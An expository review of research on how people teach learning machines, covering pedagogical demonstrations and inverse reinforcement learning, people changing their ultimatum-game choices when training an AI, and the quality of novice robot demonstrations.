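In all of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how people could teach. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked what people would do without that restriction. They showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning by reinforcement. One cleaned a room without hitting the vases, and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table to a patient. After each of six videos, from early, middle and late in training, people described in their own words how they would help the robot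 learn, which gave 204 answers.

Hilpert and colleagues sorted the content of the answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, which they call the TOSS framework.

| Part of the framework | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The behaviour that makes the teacher want to step in | The arm sometimes goes completely off the table |
| Objective | What the teacher wants the robot to do, achieve or know | The robot should make smaller, more precise movements |
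| Signal | What the teacher communicates | A map of the dirt and the furniture |
| Strategy | The teacher's general approach | Putting fewer vases in the room |

Reward and punishment were one of five kinds of signal people suggested. They also suggested corrections, demonstrations and information, and some would hold back so the robot could work things out. Others wanted to change the robot or the task instead, for instance by adding a sensor or a gripper.

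The participants watched the robot but couldn't intervene, so the study can't show whether any of their help would have worked. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because they think that live teachers distort their natural approach to make up for a robot's flaws. That may be true of some tasks, but the people who trained the looping dogs barely changed their feedback. Participants also only had to describe their help, which may have made redesigning a robot seem as easy as praising it. The question was about helping the robot in general, so it allowed a wider range of answers than a request for feedback would have.

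Many people wanted to tell the robot where the furniture was, what the medication was for or what its goal should be. These answers suggest they had in mind a robot that could understand a fact and use it in planning. The cleaning robot used a basic form of Q-learning, which stores a value for each action in each position, so it could not use such explanations.

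## Demonstrating a task in order to teach it

Some of the people who watched the robots learn wanted to demonstrate the task themselves. A demonstration consists of many actions, so a person can change how they perform it and still complete the task. For example, someone cooking chicken for dinner washes their hands quickly after touching the raw meat, but when teaching a novice they might wash them slowly and in full view, so that the novice sees that washing them matters.

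Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person being observed is only doing a task, not teaching it. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho and colleagues asked whether people act differently when they want to teach, and whether an algorithm that doesn't account for teaching learns more when they do.

### From doing to showing

Their model starts with a person who is simply doing the task. This person chooses each action by the Boltzmann model, so they usually choose well but sometimes slip. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

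P_doing(path | R) = ∏ P(a | s, R),

where R is the reward function. An observer who expects people to behave this way can work backwards from the path by Bayes' rule:

P_observing(R | path) ∝ P_doing(path | R) · P(R).

Ho and colleagues give every reward function the same prior probability, P(R). Finally, a person who is showing the task chooses a path for the belief it would produce in this observer:

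P_showing(path | R) ∝ P_observing(R | path)^α.

As before, a higher α means a stronger preference for the most informative options.

The paper's appendix applies the model to a room with two rows of three squares. The person starts in the middle of the bottom row, and the goal is in one of the top corners, X on the left or Y on the right. The person can reach X by going left and then up, or up and then left. Someone who only wants to get there has no reason to prefer either route.

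Suppose a person heading for X first goes left 45% of the time, up 45% and right 10%, and makes a mistake on their second step 10% of the time. A person heading for Y does the same with left and right swapped.

| Path | Chance if heading for X | Chance if heading for Y | Observer's belief in X | Chance when showing X, α = 1 | Chance when showing X, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then up (ends at X) | 40.5% | 1% | 98% | 49% | 83% |
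| Up, then left (ends at X) | 40.5% | 4.5% | 90% | 45% | 17% |
| Up, then right (ends at Y) | 4.5% | 40.5% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Right, then up (ends at Y) | 1% | 40.5% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The first two paths both end at X, but the observer has to allow for mistakes. Someone heading for Y would make only one mistake by going up and then left, but two by going left and then up. Going left first is therefore better evidence for X. A teacher with α = 1 prefers this path only slightly, while a teacher with α = 20 takes it most of the time.

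### Taking the clearer route

Sixty people recruited online took part in the first experiment, and the analysis covers 59. They moved around a small grid with three possible goals, and the researchers told them which one was correct. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The others had to show a partner where it was, and the researchers told them their bonus would depend on how well the partner did.

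For two of the goals, one route was more informative than the other. For example, people could reach the goal marked "&" by going right or up first, but going up was more informative because going right also suggested that they were heading for "#". Everyone had three attempts at each goal. On average, people who were showing the task took the informative route 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 times for people who were just doing it.

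The model predicted no difference for "#", but people showing it zigzagged more often, on 0.83 of the three attempts compared with 0.26. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to look as if they were heading straight for it.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a goal is enough to show where it is. The choice of route would mainly help a partner who had to guess the goal before the demonstrator reached it. The experiment shows that people change their route to teach, but not that anyone learned more as a result.

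### Detours and loops

In the second experiment, the route mattered more. Everyone could see a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles along the way were always safe. The other tiles were orange, purple or cyan, and each of these colours was either safe or carried a penalty of 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions.

The analysis covers 58 of the 60 people who took part. They first practised finding out which colours were safe and using what they had learned on a different grid. The researchers then told them which colours were safe in each round. Half just crossed the grid for points. The other half also expected to earn points from a partner, who would watch them and then cross a different grid. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that if the partner were going to cross the same grid, the best lesson would be an efficient path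 to copy.

People doing the task took efficient routes, while people demonstrating it detoured through several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and went back and forth between safe colours.

| Measure | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of colours visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Coloured tiles as a share of visits, after the first coloured tile | 82% | 87% |
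| Average number of returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Going back and forth wastes steps, but it can be informative if the observer expects people to make mistakes. Suppose the observer thinks orange is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and sees someone step onto it when a white tile would have been just as good. A person would do this half the time if orange were safe. If it were dangerous, a person with β = 1/3 would still do it 34% of the time. The observer's confidence that orange is safe therefore rises from 50% to 60%.

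If the person steps back onto white and then onto orange again, the observer's belief that orange is safe rises to 68%, and a third visit raises it to 76%. Stepping back carries no penalty whether or not orange is safe, so it doesn't cancel the evidence. This resembles the dog's positive reward cycle, except that each loop adds to the observer's belief instead of the person's reward. Repetition adds evidence only if the observer treats each step as a separate choice. An observer who suspected that the person had misremembered the safe colours would learn little from it.

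The same group used these assumptions in a later model, described in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). Simulated people doing the task had a β of 12.5, at which they almost never step on a dangerous tile by mistake, but simulated teachers planned for an observer who expects a β of 1/3. The researchers chose these values because the resulting paths looked like those of the participants. The human teachers may therefore have imagined a learner who expects people to be careless. This is only a hint, because the 2016 model fitted the showing data best when the observer expected a β between 5 and 20, at which a single step onto orange is nearly conclusive evidence that orange is safe.

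In the 2018 model, the teacher plans one step at a time and adds the observer's progress to the ordinary reward:

R_showing = R + κ · (belief in the truth after the step − belief before it),

where κ sets how much the teacher cares about teaching. If κ is 10 and only orange is in doubt, the three visits in the example add 0.96, 0.89 and 0.77 points. If each return trip cost 0.85 points, the teacher would make one and then stop.

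A reviewer of Ho and colleagues' 2016 paper pointed out that participants lost no points by taking longer paths over safe tiles, and the two groups did earn about the same number of points. Another reviewer wondered whether people who were showing simply behaved more randomly. The final paper tests this by fitting the model of doing with any amount of randomness, but that model still fits the showing group less well than the model of teaching. Milli and Dragan later found, however, that the model of teaching was the better fit for only 70% of the people told to show.

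### Learners that don't expect to be taught

Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, an existing algorithm that looks for the reward function under which the observed path is most probable. It is a literal learner, since it assumes that the person was just doing the task. It can also give each colour any value from a continuous range, whereas the model has only eight reward functions. For both human and simulated paths, the algorithm's learned values were closer overall to the true ones when it learned from showing.

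Suppose that orange and purple are both safe but the quickest route crosses only orange. From that route, the algorithm can't determine whether the person avoided purple because it was dangerous or because it was out of the way. A detour over purple shows that it is safe. People seem to have had a literal learner in mind, and the algorithm was similar enough to that learner to benefit.

The researchers may have helped the algorithm by not allowing it to give any tile except the goal a positive value. Otherwise, if someone kept returning to orange tiles, the algorithm might have inferred that those tiles were rewarding and learned to seek them out. The observer in the model can't make this mistake either, because none of its eight reward functions makes a coloured tile worth visiting for its own sake.

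People also learned more from showing. In the 2018 study by Ho and colleagues, new participants each watched one of the 464 recorded paths and judged which colours were safe. The odds of a correct judgement were 1.5 times as high for paths from the showing group. For instance, an observer who would be right 75% of the time after watching someone do the task would be right 82% of the time after watching someone show it. The researchers also told half of the observers that the person was trying to teach them. This raised the odds by a factor of only 1.14, so the demonstrator's intentions mattered more than the observer's knowledge of them.

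These teachers had the advantage of having just practised as learners, and like the necklace teachers, they knew every hypothesis their partner might consider. The researchers told them that the partner was a person, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done for a machine. Their pay didn't actually depend on any partner's score. Ho and colleagues report that everyone in the showing group received the bonus they would have earned if their partner had done as well as possible.

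The teachers could also only move around a tiny grid, when a sentence such as "orange and purple are safe" would have been enough. Sumers and colleagues found in their own teaching game that demonstrations were less likely than language to convey nuanced information.

### Taking risks to teach

In another experiment in *Communication in Action*, people lost points for taking detours. Eighty people crossed grids, losing 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry them two squares instead of one. Strong jumpers did this three-quarters of the time, and weak ones a quarter of the time. The researchers told everyone which type they had. The 41 people in the showing group also had to convey the type to a partner, and would win or lose 50 points depending on the partner's answer.

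People who were showing made about 0.7 more jumps per round with the jumpers. A larger share of their jumps also risked landing on a red tile. For example, someone who tries to jump over a red tile next to a jumper can expect to lose 2.5 points if the jumper is strong and 7.5 if it is weak. Just attempting the jump therefore suggests the jumper is strong.

Suppose a person would attempt the jump 80% of the time with a strong jumper and 20% of the time with a weak one, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. If the jump fails, an observer who considers only the outcome will put the probability that the jumper is strong at 25%. One who also considers the person's choice to jump will put it at 57%. Ho and colleagues found that a teacher has no reason to take extra risks when planning for an observer who considers only outcomes. Participants did take extra risks, which suggests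 they expected their partner to think about why they had jumped.

Showing again helped observers learn. Among another 320 people who watched the demonstrations, the odds of identifying the jumpers correctly were more than twice as high after showing as after doing. Telling the observers that the person was trying to teach made no detectable difference. A simulated literal learner also assigned the right answer a probability about 8 percentage points higher after showing than after doing.

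### Robots as teachers and learners

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) studies a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm arranges three blocks. Suppose the green and red blocks are close together, the blue one is farther away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves blue to green, blue also ends up near red, and the learner can't tell which block it was meant to join. Moving green to blue avoids the ambiguity.

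The teacher was another simulated robot. The researchers trained it to teach by giving it extra reward whenever it could correctly infer its own goal from its own movements. They gave the learner a similar reward for recognising its own goals, which also helped it recognise the teacher's. They call this learner pragmatic, although it doesn't infer whether the teacher is trying to teach. After each demonstration, the learner guessed the goal and the teacher told it whether the guess was right. The learner kept the demonstration only if it had guessed correctly.

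With both changes, the learner made faster progress and was less often confused about the goal, especially when it was given few demonstrations. This supports the idea that machines can benefit from demonstrations designed to be informative. But the teacher was a program that used the same method of inference as the learner, whereas a human teacher would have to guess how the learner makes inferences.

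### Copying the detours

Learners that infer goals can benefit from a detour because they can leave it out once they have inferred the goal. Other algorithms learn by *behavioural cloning*, copying what the demonstrator did in each situation, so a demonstration designed to teach can be worse for them than an ordinary one.

Suppose a teacher steps from a white tile onto an orange one three times, going back after the first two visits and on to the goal after the third. A learner that copies the teacher's proportions will go back from the orange tile two times out of three, so it will visit that tile three times on average before moving on. A learner that always copies the teacher's most common action on each tile will go back and forth forever. An inverse reinforcement learner could conclude from the same path that orange is safe and walk straight to the goal.

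People copy unnecessary actions too, which psychologists call overimitation. But even infants seem to be selective about which actions they copy. Ho and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment by Király and colleagues in which infants watched an adult turn on a light by touching it with their head. Some adults had their hands free, while others were using them to hold a blanket. When the adult first got the infant's attention by looking at them and calling their name, infants copied the head movement more often if the adult's hands had been free. When the adult didn't interact with the infant, there was no detectable difference between the hands-free and blanket conditions.

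Ho and colleagues' model gives a possible explanation. An adult holding a blanket has to turn on the light with their head, so the movement reveals little about the best way to do it. An adult with free hands could have used them, so if they are trying to teach, their choice suggests that using the head is important.

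## Playing a bargaining game while training an AI

People who demonstrate a task may take a longer route than usual to the same goal, but people can also change what they appear to want. Lauren Treiman, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, sometimes swipes quickly past a video so that a social media algorithm will show her fewer like it, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. This led her to ask whether other people also change their behaviour when they know an AI is learning from it, even if it costs them money.

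### Turning down money to train an AI

Treiman and two colleagues used the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down low offers, perhaps because they are angry with the proposer. In *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, a brain-imaging study of 63 people, responders rejected 44% of the offers that gave them less than half.

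In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played 24 rounds of a bargaining game online, always as the responder. The proposer was supposedly an AI in half of the rounds and another person in the rest. Each offer was between $1 and $6 out of $10, and the researchers classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair.

All participants knew they could return for a second session. The researchers told 110 of them that their choices would train an AI, which they would face in that session. A picture of a webcam reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

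People training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the other group did, but no more of the fair ones. The paper shows the acceptance rates only in a plot, but its statistical tests imply a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers. If acceptance rates varied as much as in the brain-imaging study, where the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, the gap was about 12 percentage points, or one or two more rejections out of the 12 unfair offers.

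These rejections cost very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid participants 5% of their earnings from it as a bonus. Turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked, and somebody who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up 5 cents on average. By the same rough estimate, the extra rejections cost the average participant less than a cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more money at stake, since earlier studies found that people accept more unfair offers when the sums are larger.

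The participants may also have expected to get their money back. The bonus was due to rise to 15% in the second session, so if the AI had learned to offer 10 cents more, they could recover a cent they had given up.

Treiman and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment with three groups. They told 127 people that they would face the AI they were training, and 107 that only other participants would face it. The other 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the third group, by about 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations, or roughly two or three more of the 12 offers. The two training groups did not differ significantly from each other. Both also accepted fewer fair offers than the third group, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4.

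### Five more reports of the same shift

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with this game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected unfair offers more often when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit.

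One experiment left out the webcam picture, in case people were behaving better because they felt watched, but the shift remained. In another, the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would face the AI. The results were similar, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research. This makes it less likely that people were training a fair AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them, but it also makes it harder to say whom they were trying to help.

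The change outlasted the training. When participants came back two or three days later, the researchers told them explicitly that they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session, which took only about five minutes, still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. Participants might also have wanted to be consistent, or have decided in the first session that $3 was an insult. On any of these explanations, switching off the training and testing the same people again won't show a developer how people bargain when no AI is learning from them.

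All of this evidence comes from one research group and one game. Other researchers have studied the separate question of whether people treat unfair machines differently from unfair humans. Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference in 2023. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants in which people gave up money to punish unfair machines just as often as unfair humans. But in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people made choices that lowered payoffs more often with AI partners than with human ones in all five games tested. Any such difference can't explain the effect of training, because people who were training an AI and people who weren't faced the same mixture of human and AI proposers.

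### Did people think about what they were teaching?

In the first experiment, people could reject an unfair offer either in reaction to the offer itself or to get better offers later. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) separated these motives by having people train an AI responder instead of a proposer. In the second session, this AI would respond to proposals from the person who had trained it or from other participants.

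Suppose someone is training an AI and will later make offers to it. If they accept a $2 offer during training, they earn $2 and teach the AI to accept low offers, so they may later be able to offer it $2 and keep $8. If they reject the offer, they earn nothing and may end up with an AI that rejects anything below $4, which would leave them with at most $6. Accepting is therefore more profitable in both sessions.

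Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues think this suggests that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. The rejections do show that people weren't simply maximising their earnings, but they weren't necessarily intuitive. Someone could also decide after careful thought that they want an AI that rejects unfair offers.

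Kool has raised a similar doubt about the 2024 experiments, which didn't ask people about their motives. He told WashU that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and that the experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

A later study suggests that people must at least understand what the training is for before it changes how they play. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, some participants could decide whether to let their choices train an AI for future participants, and whether to read about how this would work. Most agreed to the training without reading about it, and they behaved much like people who didn't know about the training. Those who read about it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed explanation had about the same effect as a brief one.

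The people who read the information chose to do so, and may already have cared more about fairness. If reading does cause the change, most data from everyday websites may be closer to ordinary behaviour than the earlier experiments suggest, because few users read such notices. A dataset could then include data from a minority of users who are deliberately setting an example and a majority who are behaving as usual, with no way to tell the two groups apart.

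### What an AI would learn from the rejections

The teachers with the graspability cards chose which objects to show, but they labelled each one according to their own judgement. The people in the ultimatum game could not choose the offers the AI would learn from, only their responses, and some rejected offers they would otherwise have accepted. They were trying to teach the AI a *norm*, a standard of how one ought to behave, rather than choose examples that would reveal their existing preferences more efficiently.

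This can mislead an inverse reinforcement learner. Suppose it assumes that accepting an offer of x dollars is worth

x − g · (difference between the two shares),

where g measures how much the responder dislikes unequal splits. Rejecting is worth 0. At an offer of $3, the shares differ by $4, so accepting is worth 3 − 4g. If people ordinarily accept this offer 80% of the time, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives a g of about 0.40. If they accept it only 65% of the time when they are training an AI, the estimate rises to 0.60. A literal learner would conclude that people dislike inequality about half as much again as they do when nobody is learning from them.

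The same problem could affect attempts to learn moral values from behaviour. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) describes an AI that learned about altruism in two cultural groups from how people played a cooking game. If players in such a game were more generous than usual because they wanted the AI to be generous, the AI would overestimate how altruistic they are.

Whether the extra rejections produce a fairer AI depends on how it learns, which Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants. Suppose the AI is a proposer designed to keep as much money as possible. This table uses invented acceptance rates to show how the training could work.

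| Offer | Ordinary acceptance rate | AI's average earnings | Acceptance rate during training | AI's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 50% | $4.00 | 35% | $2.80 |
| $3 | 80% | $5.60 | 65% | $4.55 |
| $4 | 92% | $5.52 | 90% | $5.40 |
| $5 | 99% | $4.95 | 99% | $4.95 |

This AI would learn to offer $3 if it learned from people's ordinary choices, and $4 if it learned from their training choices. The participants would have made its offers fairer without giving it any concern for fairness. But if people ordinarily accepted $3 only 70% of the time, the AI would learn to offer $4 from their ordinary choices too, and the extra rejections during training would not change its offer.

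Rejections could backfire with a different learner. Treiman and colleagues mention the possibility of an AI that tries to minimise the participant's earnings. It would learn from the rejections that a low offer is a good way to leave people with nothing. The participants seem to have pictured a learner that takes a rejection as disapproval, like the dog that treats a scolding as a signal.

### Which behaviour is the right target?

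Through their training choices, people may be showing the AI how they want it to behave, and for many purposes this is what a developer needs to know. Similarly, a cook who washes their hands more carefully in front of a novice is showing the novice how chicken should be handled. Treiman and colleagues mostly describe the training choices as a distortion of people's real preferences, a bias that developers need to account for.

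On this view, people's ordinary choices are a worse guide to how they think an AI should treat people than the choices they make while training it. Someone who accepts $2 from a stranger may just want the money, without thinking that people ought to make such offers. In the experiments where only others would face the AI, participants had no obvious selfish reason to reject more offers, so it is more plausible that they were expressing a view about how it should treat people. Similarly, people who rate language models' answers may reward the ones they think an AI ought to give over the ones they would choose for themselves.

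However, if people react to unfair offers without considering the consequences, as Kool suggests they might, their choices are weak evidence of what they want from an AI. The 2025 experiments make this concern more serious. An AI responder that copied the participants would turn down money, and it isn't clear that they would want an AI to do this for them.

People who train an AI may also want something that others don't. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Those users were also changing their behaviour to instil a norm. Even people with good intentions can disagree about what is fair. Treiman and colleagues give the example of how much weight to give a patient's age, urgency and time on the waiting list when deciding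 who gets donated kidneys.

People who object to the training altogether can respond by contributing less. *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studies contributors to the photo site Unsplash whose work became training data for commercial AI. Peukert and colleagues point out that creators can restrict access to their existing work, change what they make or stop making anything new. A developer who uses the remaining data to infer what people want from AI would miss the views of those who left.

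An AI also has to deal with how people actually behave. Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that people might drive especially carefully if they were training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that always stopped for them could be more dangerous. But the car doesn't necessarily have to run yellow lights itself. It could learn how to drive from careful driving and use examples of ordinary driving to predict what the car behind it will do.

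A bargaining AI could use the two kinds of data in the same way. It needs ordinary choices to predict which offers people will accept, and another source to decide how generous to be. More generosity isn't always better, especially if the AI is bargaining with somebody else's money. Araujo and Uhlig found in *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (2026) that some language models already offer the other player more than half.

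Researchers can also ask people about norms directly. To study whether people hold a language model acting for somebody to a different standard, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked participants which choices in two economic games were socially appropriate. With this method, researchers don't have to guess why somebody turned down $3. But participants can call an offer inappropriate without giving up any money, while rejecting one means losing at least a few cents.

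## Robot demonstrations collected from novices

In the experiments on showing and doing, people moved around a small grid and could easily follow the path they intended. Someone demonstrating a task with a robot arm also has to operate the arm, so the demonstration can be poor because they controlled the arm badly or because they chose the wrong thing to show. Novices have both problems, but most studies measure only one.

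### Operating the robot

A person can demonstrate a task by guiding the robot's arm by hand, by steering it with a joystick, or by moving their own hand while a sensor tracks it. The last two also work from a distance. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues compared all three in *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026). Eight people gave 168 demonstrations, teaching an arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. The robot then replayed nearly all of the demonstrations at least three times, in the same situation the person had demonstrated.

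| Method | Peg: replays that worked (length of demonstration) | Probe | Cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding the arm by hand | 88% (17 s) | 83% (20 s) | 58% (24 s) |
| Joystick | 99% (26 s) | 80% (39 s) | 53% (65 s) |
| Hand gestures | 93% (38 s) | 72% (42 s) | 49% (75 s) |

The researchers chose the tasks and situations, so this experiment measures how well participants controlled the robot. Most failures came from slipped grasps, a misaligned probe or too few loops of cable, and few came from misunderstanding the goal. With only eight participants, the smaller differences between methods may be due to chance.

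A robot that only replays a recording fails if an object has moved, so researchers usually train a policy on many demonstrations. If the policy learns by copying them (behavioural cloning), a set of demonstrations can be bad training data even if every one succeeded. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer left around a box and half steer right. A policy that averages them will drive into the box. Newer policies can represent both routes, but they also learn any strategy that works for a person but not for the robot.

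The demonstrations may also cover too few situations. If they all start from similar positions, the policy has no examples to copy when the robot is somewhere else. Small errors can take the robot into unfamiliar positions, where it makes larger errors.

### Changing what the operator sees

Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, tried to improve people's control of a simulated robot hand by changing how it looked on screen. Eighteen novices used hand tracking to make the hand put a mug in a box. Six saw the hand as it really looks. The other twelve saw only dots at its fingertips and joints, which hid less of the mug. All 11 dots were coloured for six of these people, while the rest saw colour only on the five thumb and index finger dots, with the others in grey. The coloured dots grew brighter near the mug.

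Each person made 100 attempts. The group with the coloured thumb and index finger succeeded 441 times out of 600, compared with 320 for the group that saw the real hand. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran no statistical tests on this difference because the groups were small. Success rates also varied a lot within a group, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points among those who saw the real hand. If the display did help, either the clearer view or the brightening could be responsible.

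The researchers then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations at a time from each group, so no group benefited from having more. One type of policy received a three-dimensional scan of the scene and the robot's joint positions. The other received only the positions of the 11 dots and of two points on the mug. The last two columns of the table show how often each policy put the mug in the box within 20 seconds.

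| What the operator saw | Successful attempts | Policy that received the scan | Policy that received the dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hand | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All dots coloured | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger coloured | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Real hand (four experts) | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

The group with the most successful attempts produced the least useful novice demonstrations for the policy that received the scan. For the policy that received the dots, the group's demonstrations were the most useful from novices, but only by one point. Within ten seconds, the lead was larger, at 40% to 26%. An easier interface can therefore produce more successful demonstrations without making each one more useful.

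Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that operators rely on the cues they see, and that their actions can appear inconsistent when the policy doesn't receive those cues. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw all the dots in colour also saw the points that the policy received, and this match didn't improve their demonstrations. The two types of policy also had different architectures.

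### Choosing what to demonstrate

The mug appeared at random positions, so those operators had no say in which situations the robot saw. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, studied people who did have to choose. They distinguish incorrect demonstrations from two errors of judgement, which are leaving some situations uncovered and repeating what the robot has already learned. Their measure of efficiency is

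efficiency = (share of test situations the robot can handle) / (number of demonstrations).

In the first experiment, 30 novices guided a small robot arm through a maze. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in a starting zone, and the researchers tested it from 140 points in that zone. Median efficiency was 7.6% without feedback and 13.4% when a screen showed, after each demonstration, which paths the robot would now get right. At these rates, a robot would need about 12 demonstrations without feedback, or 7 with it, to succeed from 90% of the points. The paper describes this as an improvement of about 180%, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, so the improvement is 76%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next made no significant difference.

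The second experiment took place at a horticultural site, where 36 workers taught a robot arm to remove plants from a tray with 100 positions. The arm took about 25 seconds to remove each plant, so nobody could watch it try every position. The workers were split into four groups of nine, and each person taught the task three times.

| What the robot did during the lesson | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
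| Nothing | 12.8% |
| Repeated the last demonstration | 13.9% |
| Tried a plant chosen by the worker | 15.3% |
| Tried the four corners and the centre | 23.5% |

Only the last kind of feedback made a clear difference. People who could choose any test weren't significantly more efficient than people who got no feedback, so they seem to have had trouble choosing both informative tests and informative demonstrations. Some gave several demonstrations close together and none in other parts of the tray, much like the people who took 30 nearly identical photos of a cereal box. These workers knew how to sort plants, but not how far the robot could generalise from one position to the next.

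A clumsy demonstration also lowers efficiency, so the measure reflects skill as well as choice. Hou and Eiben (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, separated skill from choice better by counting only successful demonstrations. Their 26 participants, 10 of whom had extensive machine learning experience, used a joystick to make a simulated arm push a cube past an obstacle. Each person first chose ten starting positions that they thought would help the robot most, and gave a demonstration from each.

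The robot then chose ten starting positions. For half of the people, the positions began near the goal and gradually moved farther away. For the other half, the robot chose positions where it was uncertain. Afterwards, everyone chose ten positions again, and then ten more for a similar task with a second obstacle.

Policies trained on the later choices of the people who had seen the easy-to-hard sequence had a median success rate of 90%, compared with 0% for the other group. But the researchers trained each group's policies with the algorithm that had guided that group. When the two algorithms learned from the same expert's demonstrations, their success rates on this task were 100% and about 40%, so most of the gap between the groups may come from the algorithms rather than the teachers.

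The change within each group is better evidence, because the algorithm stayed the same. The median improvement between people's first and later choices was 15 percentage points after the easy-to-hard sequence and zero in the other group. Seven of the 13 people who saw the easy-to-hard sequence said they had copied it. Teaching in that order suited their learner, which builds its own curriculum from easy to hard, but might not help a different one. The study also had no group that practised without guidance, so some of the improvement could come from practice. On the task with two obstacles, the groups' median success rates were 45% and 0%, but the groups' algorithms also differed, so this difference can't be attributed to the teaching alone.

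### Robots that show what they have learned

The horticultural workers had to wait for the robot to try a plant. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) tested a faster way for a learner to show what it has learned. When the teacher picks up an object, the learner indicates its prediction of where the object should go.

In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. The learner inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, assuming a Boltzmann-rational teacher. Each person taught it first without seeing its guesses and then while seeing them.

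The guesses improved learning only when the learner started with a strong expectation that everything went in the nearest bin. Teachers could see that it was getting objects in the outer ring wrong, and gave more demonstrations of those. The guesses made no difference for a learner with no such expectation.

Some people taught a learner that couldn't perceive shape and so could never learn the rule for the outer ring. When they saw its guesses, they gave more demonstrations, apparently trying to fix the problem, and its performance got slightly worse. But they ended up with a more accurate idea of what it could do, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on it. The lesson with guesses always came second, so practice may have contributed to these results, although it wouldn't easily explain why only one type of learner did better.

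The "brain scanner" preview didn't make people significantly more successful at training virtual dogs. A wrong guess about a particular object may be more useful because it also shows the teacher what to demonstrate next.

Huang and colleagues then tried the idea with a physical robot that turned its head towards the bin it expected. They didn't explain this to the 17 students who taught it. Teaching improved only among the nine students who worked out that the robot's gaze was related to what it had learned. The other eight thought it was watching where objects came from or nodding to show it had understood. A more explicit display avoids this ambiguity. For example, *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a robot that shows the key points of its learned movement on a monitor.

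*Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. It found that demonstrations tended to be repetitive and to cover too little when people had to give them all before the robot learned anything, though this finding is based on only four of the studies. In some of the others, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness still led people to exaggerate their movements or change their timing. People adapt to what a robot seems to know, so a misleading display can waste their effort.

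### Practising with the right answer

Another approach is to train the teachers in advance. As with the instructions for teaching the angry face, the researchers first work out what an ideal teacher would do. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) describes two experiments with 32 novices each, one with a simulated robot arm and one with a real arm. The researchers chose the situations themselves because people find it hard to choose good ones. A screen showed the arm's position, and the novice gave an action, which appeared as an arrow. The arrow stood for a force in the simulation and a movement with the real arm.

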